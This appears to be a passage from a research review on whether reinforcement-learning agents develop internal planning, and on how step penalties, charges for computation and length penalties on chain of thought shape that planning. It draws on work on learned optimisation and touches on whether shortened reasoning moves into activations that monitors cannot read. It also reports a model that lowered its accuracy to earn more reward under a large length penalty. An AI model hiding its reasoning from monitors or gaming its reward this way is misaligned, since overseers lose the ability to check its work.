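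Some of the do-nothing actions may have had nothing to do with thinking. Once a box is stuck, an agent that can stand still for a penalty of 0.05 per step should do so until time runs out. Hanna and Corrado ruled out this kind of stalling by assumption. Here it would make do-nothing actions more common as their penalty falls, just as the switch from pacing to waiting would. Counting only the do-nothing actions before the first push, in levels the agent goes on to solve, would remove most of these cases.

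The same incentive may help explain why the networks solved fewer levels. Early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, an agent that keeps moving accumulates a discounted penalty of up to 3.33, while one that stands still, at 0.05 per step, accumulates at most 1.67. Training could then favour standing still before the agent has learned to solve any levels, much as the agents on the invisible path learned not to explore. The rewards for placing single boxes counter this incentive, so it may have slowed learning without stopping it.

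Despite these problems, the experiment shows that much of the stalling is deliberate, in the sense that training shaped it in response to the penalty for stalling. We would not expect accidental cycles to give way to do-nothing actions as the penalty for doing nothing fell. An agent that turned back only because it had changed its plan would not make this switch either, unless it had also learned to wait until the plan was ready.

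The experiment does not show what the step penalty contributes to planning, because the researchers varied only the penalty for one way of waiting and kept the penalty for moving at 0.1 in every version. The break-even rule implies, though this is untested, that if failed episodes run long and γ stays at 0.97, removing the penalty from all actions would barely change how much pacing is worthwhile.

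## Which other training conditions favour internal planning?

If removing the step penalty would barely change how much pacing is worthwhile, something else probably made planning useful. The DRC was trained on a game in which a mistake can make a level unsolvable, with more levels than it could memorise. It runs several ticks per move, keeps its memory between moves and was trained for up to two billion steps. Researchers have varied some of these conditions, but usually to measure performance and only sometimes to test for planning.

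### A theory of when search pays

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) asks when training would produce a network that searches for good actions rather than a collection of heuristics. The paper treats training as a limited number of bits of optimisation, each of which halves the set of remaining candidate policies. Training can use these bits to tune the network's responses directly, or to build a procedure that works out a response to each case as it arises.

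Suppose an environment has N cases that each need a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. The network performs x bits of optimisation on each case at run time, and building a procedure that can do this takes f(x) bits of training. The remaining bits have to be shared among all N cases, so each case receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

An extra bit at run time is worthwhile as long as building it takes fewer than N bits of training. As an invented example, suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With ten cases, the best choice is x = 5, which gives each case 1,002.5 bits, only slightly more than the 1,000 it would get from tuning alone. With 1,000 cases, it is best to put everything into the procedure, which gives each case 100 bits instead of the 10 it would get from tuning alone.

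Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised, without running experiments, that several other conditions would favour learned search, including pressure for short programs, a memory, and a path by which training can reach the search procedure through small improvements. They thought pressure for fast computation would work against it. They expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. But the DRC, a tiny network from that year, appears to search for routes, so at least a limited kind of search seems to become useful earlier than they expected.

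### Levels too varied to memorise

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC on 900,000 levels. With four possible moves, a 30-step solution takes 60 bits, so 900,000 such solutions would take 54 million bits. The network has 1.29 million weights of 32 bits each, or 41 million bits, so it couldn't store the solutions move by move even if it could use every bit. A list of solutions also wouldn't help it with new levels.

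That rules out a lookup table but not heuristics. A rule such as "never push a box into a corner without a target" helps on all Sokoban levels, so they don't each need a completely different policy, and N in the formula is much smaller than the number of levels. The small DRC scores highly on the unfiltered levels even when its memory is reset before every move, which suggests that short computations and shared rules are enough to solve many of them.

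In the best available test of variety in training levels, Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, and the larger DRC still generalised well. But they measured only success, so we don't know whether the networks trained on fewer levels also planned less. Finding out would require probing networks trained on, say, 100, 10,000 and 900,000 levels.

Bush and colleagues found that their agent, trained only on levels with four boxes, also forms plans on levels with five or six, and they show examples in which those plans connect the boxes to targets. We would expect this from a general procedure for growing routes, but it doesn't show that variety produced the procedure.

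Internal planning might not require varied training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on a single long maze. A program that lists every turn would be long, while a general path-finding method is fairly short. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it could produce a path-finder that solves all mazes.

### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Guez and colleagues expected thinking time to matter most where wrong decisions can't be undone. The rewards in Sokoban support this. Ignoring the box rewards, a push that makes a 30-step level unsolvable loses the agent roughly twelve times as much discounted reward as a two-step detour.

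In a game where the player can undo every move, a bad move wastes only time, and only the discount, the time limit and the step penalty discourage wasting time. The step penalty should therefore account for more of the incentive to plan in such a game than in Sokoban, where planning mainly prevents irreversible mistakes that would forfeit the finishing bonus.

Irreversible mistakes don't seem to be necessary for training to favour internal planning. In the puzzle Lights Out, the player has to reproduce a target pattern by pressing switches, each of which flips itself and its neighbours. Pressing the same switch again undoes the move. In Rush Hour, the player slides cars to clear an exit, and can always slide them back. Neither game has dead ends, yet in experiments described below, networks that compute for longer do much better at them. Mistakes in these games can still matter, because a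 4×5 Lights Out grid has over a million patterns and a player who moves aimlessly is unlikely to reach the target.

Networks that have no memory can also do well in environments with dead ends. In Boxworld, the agent collects keys that open boxes containing other keys, and opening the wrong box can leave it stuck. Guez and colleagues found that the DRC solved about 80% of these levels after 200 million steps and the best ResNet about 50%, but several kinds of network eventually solved almost all of them.

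A cleaner test would let the Sokoban player pull boxes as well as push them, and change nothing else. If the network's plans were just as good, irreversibility would not be an important cause.

### Computation for each decision

The earlier arithmetic about thinking assumed that an agent can do better by computing for longer. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is true for some tasks. It represents a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads the state as a string of n bits and chooses one of two actions. A policy has a time budget t if it always answers within t(n) steps. Each policy's program must also be shorter than some fixed length, since real agents have finite storage.

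Their first theorem compares a budget t with a smaller budget that grows more slowly than t/log t. For instance, t could be n² and the smaller budget n. They prove that there is a task that some policy solves perfectly in about t steps, but on which every policy with the smaller budget gets an arbitrarily lower return.

1. Each state consists of the text of a program followed by padding.
2. The correct action is the opposite of what that program would choose in this very state, provided it answers within t/log t steps.
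3. A policy with the larger budget can simulate the program and reverse its answer. The simulation has some overhead, which is where the logarithm comes from.
4. A policy with the smaller budget must fail when the state contains its own program. Whatever it chooses, the correct action is the opposite.

Each episode lasts one action, and a wrong action has a reward of −R. Every permitted program has some chance of appearing, so making R larger lowers the fast policy's return without limit. But the fast policy may hardly ever fail. If programs could be up to 100 bits long, the proof would guarantee a failure only about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ episodes. The return can therefore be "arbitrarily lower" because the punishment can be arbitrarily large, and the theorem doesn't imply that extra computation is often useful.

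The second theorem concerns generalisation. In this task, every correct action removes one bit of padding, a wrong action ends the episode without a reward, and the agent receives a reward when the padding is gone. Training uses only short strings, of which there are finitely many, so a fast policy can look up the right answers in a table and earn as much as the best policy, as long as the table fits within the limit on program length. But it fails on infinitely many longer strings.

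The table and the general algorithm therefore have the same return during training, so something other than reward has to favour the algorithm, such as a preference for short programs. The same could happen in Sokoban if the training levels were easy enough for heuristics to solve.

Hanna and Corrado proved that an optimal policy never needs to stop and think, but their proof sets no limit on what a policy can compute at once. The new theorems fill that gap. Neither is about planning as such, because the correct action depends on simulating a program, not on predicting where the agent's own actions will lead.

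Ghugare and colleagues also trained networks on 31 tasks. Their recurrent network applies the same gated layer several times to each observation and starts from a blank memory at every move, so the number of passes changes only the computation per decision. They compared it with a ResNet with about five times as many weights and about twice the computation, and with a plain feed-forward network with about as many weights as the recurrent one. The table gives final success rates in per cent on some of the training tasks. In the box tasks, the agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets.

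| Task | Recurrent, ten passes | ResNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, moved between neighbouring quarters of the board | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Four boxes, two of them off target | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In the puzzles, performance often peaked at five passes. More passes also considerably improved performance on robot tasks that require long chains of reasoning, but helped only a little on navigation tasks. The recurrent network also usually did better than the ResNet on tasks longer than any in training.

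More computation could have helped the agent explore better or learn more from the same experience. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a second, passive agent on data collected by the first. Success rose most when the passive agent made five passes, even though the agent collecting the data made only one and performed poorly. A one-pass agent trained on a five-pass agent's data did worse than a one-pass agent that collected its own. In these tasks, the network's capacity to compute evidently mattered more than the data it was trained on. If the same holds in Sokoban, a step penalty that only improves exploration would have a limited effect.

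The researchers also estimated how much return a five-pass agent would lose if a one-pass agent took over for a few moves. The loss was greatest in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their targets. The DRC also does most of its pacing early.

Most of the benefit of extra passes disappeared when the researchers replaced the gated layer with a repeated ResNet block. They didn't look for plans inside any of these networks, so the experiments show only that extra computation helps on tasks where planning would be useful.

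### Spending more computation on harder positions

Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, looked inside a network whose computation varies from one position to the next. Their network passes its internal state through the same small transformer block again and again. After every loop it produces a probability for each action, and it stops once these probabilities settle. The rule is

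D(p(ℓ−1), p(ℓ)) < 0.001,

where p(ℓ) is the set of probabilities after loop ℓ and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The network makes between 2 and 16 loops per move in training. No reward depends on the number of loops, and the network carries no memory to the next move.

The looped network has about 0.5 million weights. The researchers compared it with a network of 16 separate blocks, which has 16 times as many weights and uses as much computation as the looped network at its maximum. On Sokoban, the looped network had roughly twice the success rate of the larger one. It also did better than a DRC(3,3) whose memory was reset between moves. A single block applied once learned almost nothing. On 20 robot tasks, the looped network and the 16-block network performed about equally, with average success rates of 69.7% and 68.5% respectively.

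The researchers looked for plans by training probes to predict future pushes in an optimal solution. Each prediction was one of 16 combinations of box and direction. These probes test whether the network has information about a good solution, whereas Bush and colleagues' probes predicted the agent's own moves. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Push to predict | Before any loop | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
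|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 27 | 50 | 75 |
| Sixteenth | 16 | 27 | 30 |

Accuracy on the fourth push rose from 30% after one loop to 45% after 16. The loops mostly improve the next few pushes, and the later part of the plan stays rough. Choosing at random among pushes that don't run into anything would get the next push right 42% of the time, so the first loop improves little on chance. The researchers did not edit the network's activations, so it is unclear whether the network uses this information to choose its moves. The evidence that this network plans is therefore weaker than the evidence for the DRC.

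In levels that the network went on to solve, the number of loops also rose with the number of pushes remaining, from about 6 with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. In levels that it failed, the two had no clear relation. Planning would be expected to produce the rise in solved levels, but a set of heuristics might also take longer to settle when many pushes remain, because those positions have more loose boxes and more plausible moves.

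Limiting the network to 4 or 8 loops substantially reduced its success, while always using 16 loops worked as well as stopping early. More than 95% of runs stopped before the sixteenth loop. So most positions need only moderate computation, and a minority need a great deal. Rusch and colleagues extend the proof by Ghugare and colleagues to cases where difficulty varies in this way. They construct a task in which easy states are common and hard ones are rare. On this task, a policy that stops early when it can takes average time proportional to n, while a perfect policy that always takes the same time needs more than n².

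The looped network can compute for longer on a hard position without moving, whereas the DRC has to walk around to do so. A step penalty would therefore have no direct effect on how long the looped network computes.

### Memory between decisions

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation a Sokoban network needs within each step when it can also continue computing at the next. They trained networks similar to the DRC for 50 million steps, with γ = 0.97 and a single pass through the layers per move. Only half the networks kept their memory between moves. They varied the number of layers within each of three computation budgets, so networks with more layers had to be narrower or have fewer parallel parts in each layer. The table gives the percentage of unfiltered test levels that the largest-budget networks solved.

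| Layers | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| 16 | 88.6 | 93.0 |

With memory, performance stopped improving beyond two to four layers, whatever the budget. Without memory, the networks with the largest budget were still improving at 16 layers, though the last eight layers added only one percentage point. Under the two smaller budgets, networks with 16 layers did slightly worse than those with eight.

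Part of the gap arises because each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. A one-layer network without memory therefore can't connect a box to a distant target, whereas memory lets information travel a little further at every move. The decline of the deep networks with memory may also reflect the training method, which cuts off learning signals that reach far back in time. But the basic result doesn't depend on the complicated memory cells of an LSTM. Networks with memory again needed fewer layers when the researchers used a simpler design, in which memory added only one connection from the previous step.

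They then applied Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's route to two of the networks with memory. At first, the four-layer network had more of its future route in memory than the two-layer network, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. Both solved almost the same share of levels. A one-layer network also narrowed the gap to an eight-layer one but never fully closed it. This is good evidence that a shallow network can spread its planning over several moves.

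When each move incurs a penalty, planning lowers the return only if it takes extra moves. Under the reward scheme of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, each extra step on a 30-step level lowers the return by about 0.23, so a two-layer network that waited three extra steps for its plan would lose about 0.7. It would lose nothing if it finished the plan while walking to the first box, because it had to make those moves anyway. The DRC takes more than six steps on average to place its first box, which gives it at least 18 ticks to plan without extra moves.

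A step penalty discourages planning only when planning requires extra moves. This fits the claim that the penalty mainly affects when a network plans. A higher penalty should have the most effect on shallow networks, and on levels where a dangerous push is available straight away. Anokhin and colleagues varied the layers and the memory but not the penalty, so this remains a prediction. Comparing how many steps their two-layer and four-layer networks take on the same levels would show whether the shallower one takes extra moves to gain time for planning.

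The looped network and the ResNet both solve Sokoban without memory. However, memory reduces the computation a network needs before each move and lets the network use the moves themselves as thinking time.

### Length of training

A network might plan early in training and later replace planning with heuristics, much as a chess player stops calculating in familiar positions. The DRC gives some reason to suspect this, because its planning effect appeared within 70 million steps and then slowly declined on medium levels.

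The effect faded on medium levels but persisted on hard ones, which suggests that heuristics did not replace planning altogether. They may have replaced it only on medium levels, but other explanations fit equally well. The network may have learned when to think, as Taufeeque and colleagues suggested, or how to form the same plan in fewer ticks.

A decline in percentage points can also be misleading, because a better network has fewer failures left to correct. The fully trained network solves 76.6% of medium levels, and six thinking steps add 4.7 points, which is 20% of the remaining failures. If an earlier copy solved 65% and gained 6 points, its gain would be only 17% of its failures. Thinking would then have become more effective with further training, even though the planning effect fell from 6 points to 4.7.

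Late in training, the incentives favour finishing levels in fewer steps over solving more of them. The network solves 99.3% of levels like those it trains on. If planning solved the other 0.7%, the average return would rise by about 0.04, but saving one step on every 30-step level would add 0.23. Without a step penalty, the figures would be about 0.03 and 0.19, so the discount alone would create nearly the same pressure. This pressure should favour networks that plan faster, which would reduce the benefit of extra thinking steps.

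In the fully trained network, after two billion training steps, removing long-term memory from the channels that hold its routes still cut its success rate by more than half. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that heuristics replaced planning. The network may have come to use heuristics for some easy decisions, but overall it still depends on its plans.

A network also needs far fewer than two billion steps to start planning. The competition between routes had developed by 19 million steps, and Anokhin and colleagues' networks had readable plans after 50 million. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' condition that training must be able to reach a search procedure through small improvements. They worried that much of a search algorithm might have to be present before it helped. In the DRC, a route that extends only a few squares can already improve the next push, so a partly formed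 mechanism is useful.

### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure for short programs to favour learned search, because a search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Sharing weights is one form of this pressure, since a network that reuses a block has fewer weights to store separate rules. The looped network's advantage over a network with 16 separate blocks and the recurrent network's advantage over a ResNet with five times as many weights are both consistent with this expectation.

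This comparison is hard to interpret, because a large network without shared weights may simply be harder to train. More sharing also isn't always better. Guez and colleagues compared three ways of arranging nine layers of computation. One layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times. Nine separate layers learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the three repeated layers. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in all three designs, so planning doesn't seem to require heavy sharing.

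Pressure for fast computation should have the opposite effect. If a network has little time to respond, useful rules learned in training will help it more than a search it can't finish. The looped network's lower success with 4 or 8 loops is consistent with this, since heuristics evidently didn't make up for the missing time. The DRC(1,1), which makes one pass through one layer per move, has poorer long-range plans than the DRC(3,3), though it also has fewer weights. A memory relaxes the time limit by letting a network continue its computation at the next move. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour search for this reason, and the results of Anokhin and colleagues match that expectation.

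Hubinger and colleagues argued that penalising the time a network takes to compute its answer discourages search. Their argument does not necessarily apply to a step penalty, which depends on the number of actions. A DRC that runs 30 ticks before a move incurs the same penalty as one that runs three. The two penalties coincide only when the agent has to move to get more time to compute, as the original DRC does when it paces.

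## What happens when the computation itself is charged for?

Training can penalise an agent for its actions, its internal computation or, in a language model, the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) it writes. These penalties are easy to confuse because they often rise together. In the table, T is the number of actions, n(t) is the number of ticks the network runs before action t, and L is the number of tokens.

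| Cost | Total | Expected effect on internal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | cT | Favours planning during ticks that need no extra action |
| Computation charge | κ(n(1) + … + n(T)) | Removes computation that improves the action too little |
| Length penalty | λL | Shortens written reasoning, with an uncertain effect on unwritten reasoning |

The original DRC always runs three ticks per action, so a penalty of κ per tick would be the same as a step penalty of 3κ. The two penalties differ only if the network can choose how long to compute.

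Six steps of pacing give the DRC 18 extra ticks and lower its discounted return on a 50-step level by about 0.49. If it could run those ticks without moving, with a penalty of 0.005 each, they would lower the return by only 0.09. Six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and a 50-step solution is worth about 2.9 more than a failure, so the average gain would be about 0.14. Because this gain is larger than 0.09 but smaller than 0.49, thinking on every medium level would be worthwhile, whereas pacing on every level is not.

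A length penalty combines the other two penalties. Each token is an action that delays the answer, and it also gives the model another pass through its network. In this respect, a language model that writes out its reasoning resembles the pacing DRC. But each token also gives the model text it can read later, whereas pacing leaves the board unchanged.

### The value of a computation

*Rational metareasoning* is the study of how an agent should decide what to compute. Its central quantity is the value of a computation:

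E[value of the action chosen afterwards] − value of the action chosen now − cost.

Suppose an agent prefers a move worth 5, and a computation has a 10% chance of revealing another move worth 8. The expected gain is 0.3, so the computation is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.3. A computation that can only confirm the first move isn't worth any penalty, however thorough it is.

An agent rarely knows the expected gain in advance, and estimating it takes computation too. Later methods therefore let training find out when to stop. In Adaptive Computation Time, which Graves introduced in 2016, a recurrent network has an extra unit that decides when to halt. Training minimises

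task loss + τ × ponder cost,

where the ponder cost grows with the number of steps and τ sets its weight.

PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, gives the network a probability of stopping at each step. If q(n) is the overall probability of stopping after step n, and ℓ(n) is the prediction loss at that step, training minimises

Σ q(n)ℓ(n) + βD(q, G).

G is a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step, and D measures how far q is from G. This second term can favour more steps. If G has an average of five steps, a network that always stops after one is penalised, even if one is all it needs. The average number of steps a network takes therefore partly reflects the designer's choice of G.

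Both methods learn from prediction errors, so stopping the computation affects only the current prediction. But when an agent stops computing, it acts, and its action determines what it sees next.

### Adaptive Internal Computation

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) train an agent to decide when to stop, using the reward that follows each decision. They call their method Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC).

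1. An encoder turns the observation into a list of numbers, z(0).
2. A small block refines this list up to eight times, using the same weights each time: z(d) = z(d−1) + F(z(d−1)).
3. After each refinement, the network computes a probability for each action, an estimate of the return and a probability h(d) of stopping now.
4. When it stops, it draws an action from the current probabilities.

To stop after refinement d, the network must have continued after all the earlier ones. The overall probability of stopping there is therefore

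q(d) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(d−1)) × h(d),

except at the last permitted refinement, where it has to stop. Salla and Stepputtis give an example with at most four refinements and stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25. The network then stops after one refinement 20% of the time, after two 48%, after three 8% and after four 24%, which gives an average of 2.36.

The method treats the stopping depth and the action as a single decision with probability q(d)π(a | d), where π(a | d) is the probability of action a after d refinements. If the decision turns out better than expected, training makes both the depth and the action more likely, so the method needs no examples of the right depth. The computation charge is λ times the expected depth divided by the maximum depth, which is 0.59λ in the example.

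Discounting applies only between actions, so eight refinements before an action discount the reward no more than one does. Training with the computation penalty lowers the expected depth in the states the agent visited, but it doesn't credit an action for leading to states that need less computation.

Salla and Stepputtis prove that it can help to vary the depth from state to state. Suppose a share ε of states is hard and needs K refinements, while one refinement is enough for the rest. Stopping after d refinements in a hard state, with d below K, loses at least Δ(1 − d/K). An ideal agent uses K refinements only in hard states and loses nothing, with an average depth of

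b = 1 + ε(K − 1).

An agent that chooses its depth without regard to the state, averaging at most b refinements, has an expected loss of at least Δ(1 − b/K) in a hard state, and so at least εΔ(1 − b/K) over all states. If 10% of states are hard and need eight refinements, the ideal agent averages 1.7 refinements. If losses are as small as the theorem allows, an agent that always stops after one refinement loses 0.0875Δ, and one that also averages 1.7 but ignores the state still loses 0.079Δ.

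The theorem assumes that the ideal agent already knows which states are hard, so it shows what benefit is possible but not that training will achieve it. Recognising when to continue may be especially difficult in planning. Stopping at the first refinement that gains less than the charge is optimal if each refinement gains no more than the one before. But a route that grows from both ends may be of little use until the ends meet. If three refinements gain nothing and a fourth gains 1, at a charge of 0.1 each, an agent that judges each refinement separately will never reach the fourth. AIC learns from the eventual return, so it can in principle learn to continue.

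On 12 tasks, with five training runs each, AIC used an average of 3.3 refinements out of a possible eight. On nine tasks it earned more reward than fixed-depth networks tuned for the eight-refinement limit, and it tied on one and did worse on two. Against the best fixed-depth network at any limit up to eight, it did better on seven tasks, only three of them by a statistically significant margin, tied on one and did worse on four. The table shows some of the results, and each task has its own reward scale.

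| Task | AIC | Best fixed-depth network | Its refinement limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 0.521 | 0.510 | 4 |
| PickCube (a robot arm picking up a cube) | 0.493 | 0.491 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 0.935 | 0.933 | 8 |
| FourRooms (navigation on a grid) | 0.951 | 0.973 | 8 |
| RareEvent (stacking cubes with occasional misalignment) | 0.592 | 0.634 | 1 |

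Running fewer refinements doesn't always save much time. On four control and robotics tasks, AIC reduced the time per decision by 31% to 44% compared with always using eight refinements. On a language task, it ran 49% fewer refinements but saved only 7.8% of the time, because encoding the input with a language model took most of the time.

### Why saving computation is not evidence of planning

A network that computes less may be planning more efficiently, planning less, or skipping useless computation. AIC's refinements could sharpen the network's perception or combine several rules of thumb. In the language task, AIC decides whether one sentence follows from another, so it has no future actions to plan. Salla and Stepputtis contrast AIC with methods that search a tree or run a learned model, and they don't claim that it plans.

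The researchers did test whether the network depends on the refinements it chooses to make. They forced it to act after a single refinement in the states where it had used the most and, for comparison, in random states. On the nine tasks where AIC had beaten the fixed-depth network tuned for the same limit, this lowered the reward by an average of 0.089 in the high-refinement states and 0.043 in the random ones. But the high-refinement states also had more refinements to remove. When the researchers removed equal numbers, the difference fell from 0.046 to 0.012. So the network relies on refinement a little more where it uses more of it, but most of the apparent effect came from the amount removed.

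Another experiment compared AIC with versions that always made one refinement. On PickCube, adaptive stopping raised the reward by about 0.05 but used about three and a half times as many refinements. A separately trained network that always made four refinements did about as well as AIC. The evidence is therefore clearer that extra computation helps than that adaptive stopping does.

Computation doesn't have to be penalized to vary with difficulty either, as Rusch and colleagues' looped Sokoban network shows. But a penalty may affect where the computation is used. *Latent Memory Palace* (2026) describes a robot-control policy that takes a variable number of internal reasoning steps before acting. The number of steps fell sharply early in training, then gradually rose as the policy learned to use them. The paper also describes a system that represents actions as tokens, trained with and without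 a length penalty. Gripper movements took fewer tokens with the penalty, and the allocation of tokens was more arbitrary without it. Even a sensible allocation doesn't show that the tokens contain plans.

### When thinking takes time

Even without an explicit penalty for computation, thinking can reduce an agent's reward because it takes time the agent could spend acting. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an agent to make this trade-off in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*.

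The agent moves through a 4×4 maze whose opposite edges connect. It has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal and return to it as often as possible. Each time it reaches the goal, it receives a reward and reappears at a random location. At every decision it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a *rollout*, which takes 120 milliseconds. In a rollout, the agent simulates up to eight moves from its own policy, using a learned model of the maze. The simulated moves, and whether they reached the imagined goal, become part of its next input. The agent was trained to maximize its total reward, with no discount and no step penalty.

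A rollout takes as long as 0.3 moves, so rollouts are worthwhile if they shorten the route by more than 0.3 moves on average. About 30% of the trained agent's decisions were rollouts. The agent used them more often when it was far from the goal and had just appeared in a new place. It performed worse when the researchers prevented rollouts or kept the same number but shuffled their timing.

The researchers also forced the agent to make a set number of rollouts before returning to the goal. Its routes became shorter as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. To test whether extra computation alone explained this, they let the network run for just as long but withheld the rollouts' results. Its routes improved much less. A rollout that reached the imagined goal made the agent more likely to take that rollout's first move, while an unsuccessful one made it less likely. These tests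 show that the agent uses the imagined consequences of its moves, which is harder to show for the DRC.

However, the researchers built the planning procedure into the agent, so the agent only had to learn when to use it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to ration planning under a time limit, without a step penalty, but not that time pressure makes a network develop planning. Smaller networks often made more rollouts, and networks of all sizes made fewer as training went on. Both findings fit Hanna and Corrado's argument that thinking is useful while an agent's immediate response is poor.

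Jensen and colleagues compared the agent with 94 people who played the same maze game for a bonus. They estimated each person's thinking time by subtracting the delay typical of rounds in which the game displayed the best path. Like the agent, people thought longer when they were far from the goal and before their first move from a new location. The correlation between human thinking time and the agent's probability of making a rollout was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after the researchers accounted for distance to the goal. Distance alone predicted human thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.27.

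They also reanalysed recordings from three rats in a changing maze. While a rat stands still, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, can fire in a sequence that represents a path. These *replays* tended to avoid walls and pass through the goal. The rat's next move matched the first step of the replay 62% of the time when the replay reached the goal, and 40% when it didn't. This is consistent with rats using replays to plan, but a rat that already intended to go to the goal might also be more likely to replay the route.

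Unlike people, the rats didn't pause for longer when the goal was further away. Each rat had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so it could have planned during the delay without losing much. If that explanation is right, pauses are a poor measure of planning when planning takes up no useful time, as when a Sokoban agent plans on the way to its first box.

Planning also takes time away from learning. In *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues trained an explicit planner that simulated a set number of possible futures before each action. They fixed the total computing time, so an agent that planned for longer gained less experience. In a car-driving task, agents completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per action, 332 with 32 and 93 with 128. The agents with 32 simulations performed best, and an intermediate number was also best in two other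 tasks. So if a network's ticks slow down training, comparing planning across tick counts could give one result when networks train for the same number of steps and another when they train for the same computing time.

### Length penalties in language models

Reasoning language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Long chains take time and computing power, so many researchers now train models to shorten them. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple scheme in which a correct answer of L tokens earns a reward of 1 − λL and a wrong answer earns nothing. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests a version that subtracts λL from the reward whether the answer is right or wrong.

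Whether wrong answers are also penalized matters most on hard problems. Suppose λ = 0.0001 per token, and writing 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000 raises a model's chance of success from 10% to 15%. If only correct answers incur the penalty, the expected reward rises from 0.09 to 0.12, so the extra reasoning is worthwhile. If every answer incurs it, the expected reward falls from 0 to −0.05. As with step penalties, the incentive depends on what happens after failure.

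Other schemes don't use a fixed price per token. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three:

- *ThinkPrune* sets a maximum length. As *Learning When to Stop* (2025) explains, it cuts off longer responses, which then usually earn nothing because they contain no answer, and gradually lowers the limit.
- *L1* puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
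- A *group length penalty* rewards correct responses for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same problem.

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys other variants, including some that apply the penalty only after the model reaches a target accuracy.

Even a tiny penalty can create strong pressure to be brief on problems the model always solves, because of how the training algorithm scales rewards. Several of these studies use group relative policy optimisation, which samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels the penalty coefficient λ. With two correct answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the shorter scores about +1 and the longer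 about −1, whether λ is 0.0001 or 0.00001.

With a large penalty, a model can also earn more reward by being less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* reports results for a model with one billion weights at λ = 0.005, where every answer incurred the penalty. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the average reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Accuracy (%) | Mean length (tokens) | Average reward |
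|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9 | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6 | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6 | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The model lost a third of its accuracy but increased its reward because the penalty on computation was large. This doesn't show that shorter reasoning must be worse.

Penalties that target unhelpful steps can do better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the probability of the correct answer and penalises the least useful steps most. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average, while accuracy rose by 5.7% relative to the original model. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the training's reward for correct answers rather than from the penalty, because the original model was tested without this training.

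The effect also varies between models. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that its penalty shortened the output of a 7-billion-weight model much more than that of a 1.5-billion-weight model, and that a model could still answer correctly with 90% less reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained with different length controls and found that accuracy could level off or fall as outputs became longer. Even then, the model's most frequent answer was correct more often, so longer reasoning may have improved its typical answer while making individual answers more variable.

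### Where the omitted reasoning goes

A model that writes less but stays accurate may have moved some of its reasoning into its activations. It may also have dropped text that didn't help it reach the answer, or expressed the same steps in fewer words. Measuring only length and accuracy is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Researchers disagree about why writing out steps helps. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts the view that the steps help because of their content with the view that they help mainly because each token gives the model more computation before it answers. Earlier experiments supported the second view by finding that even incorrect reasoning could help if it was long enough. Judging by its title, the paper favours content over length. A length penalty removes both content and computation, so the result doesn't show which one the model was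 using.

The second account also limits how much reasoning a model can move from written tokens into its internal computation. A language model with 16 layers can perform at most 16 sequential layers of computation per token. Cutting its reasoning from 78 tokens to 29 therefore reduces the longest possible sequence from 1,248 layers to 464, though the model may use the remaining layers better.

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) provide evidence that some of the text is padding. They interrupted a model after each reasoning step and asked for its answer. They counted any steps after it could first answer correctly as padding, then trained a probe to recognise padding from the model's activations.

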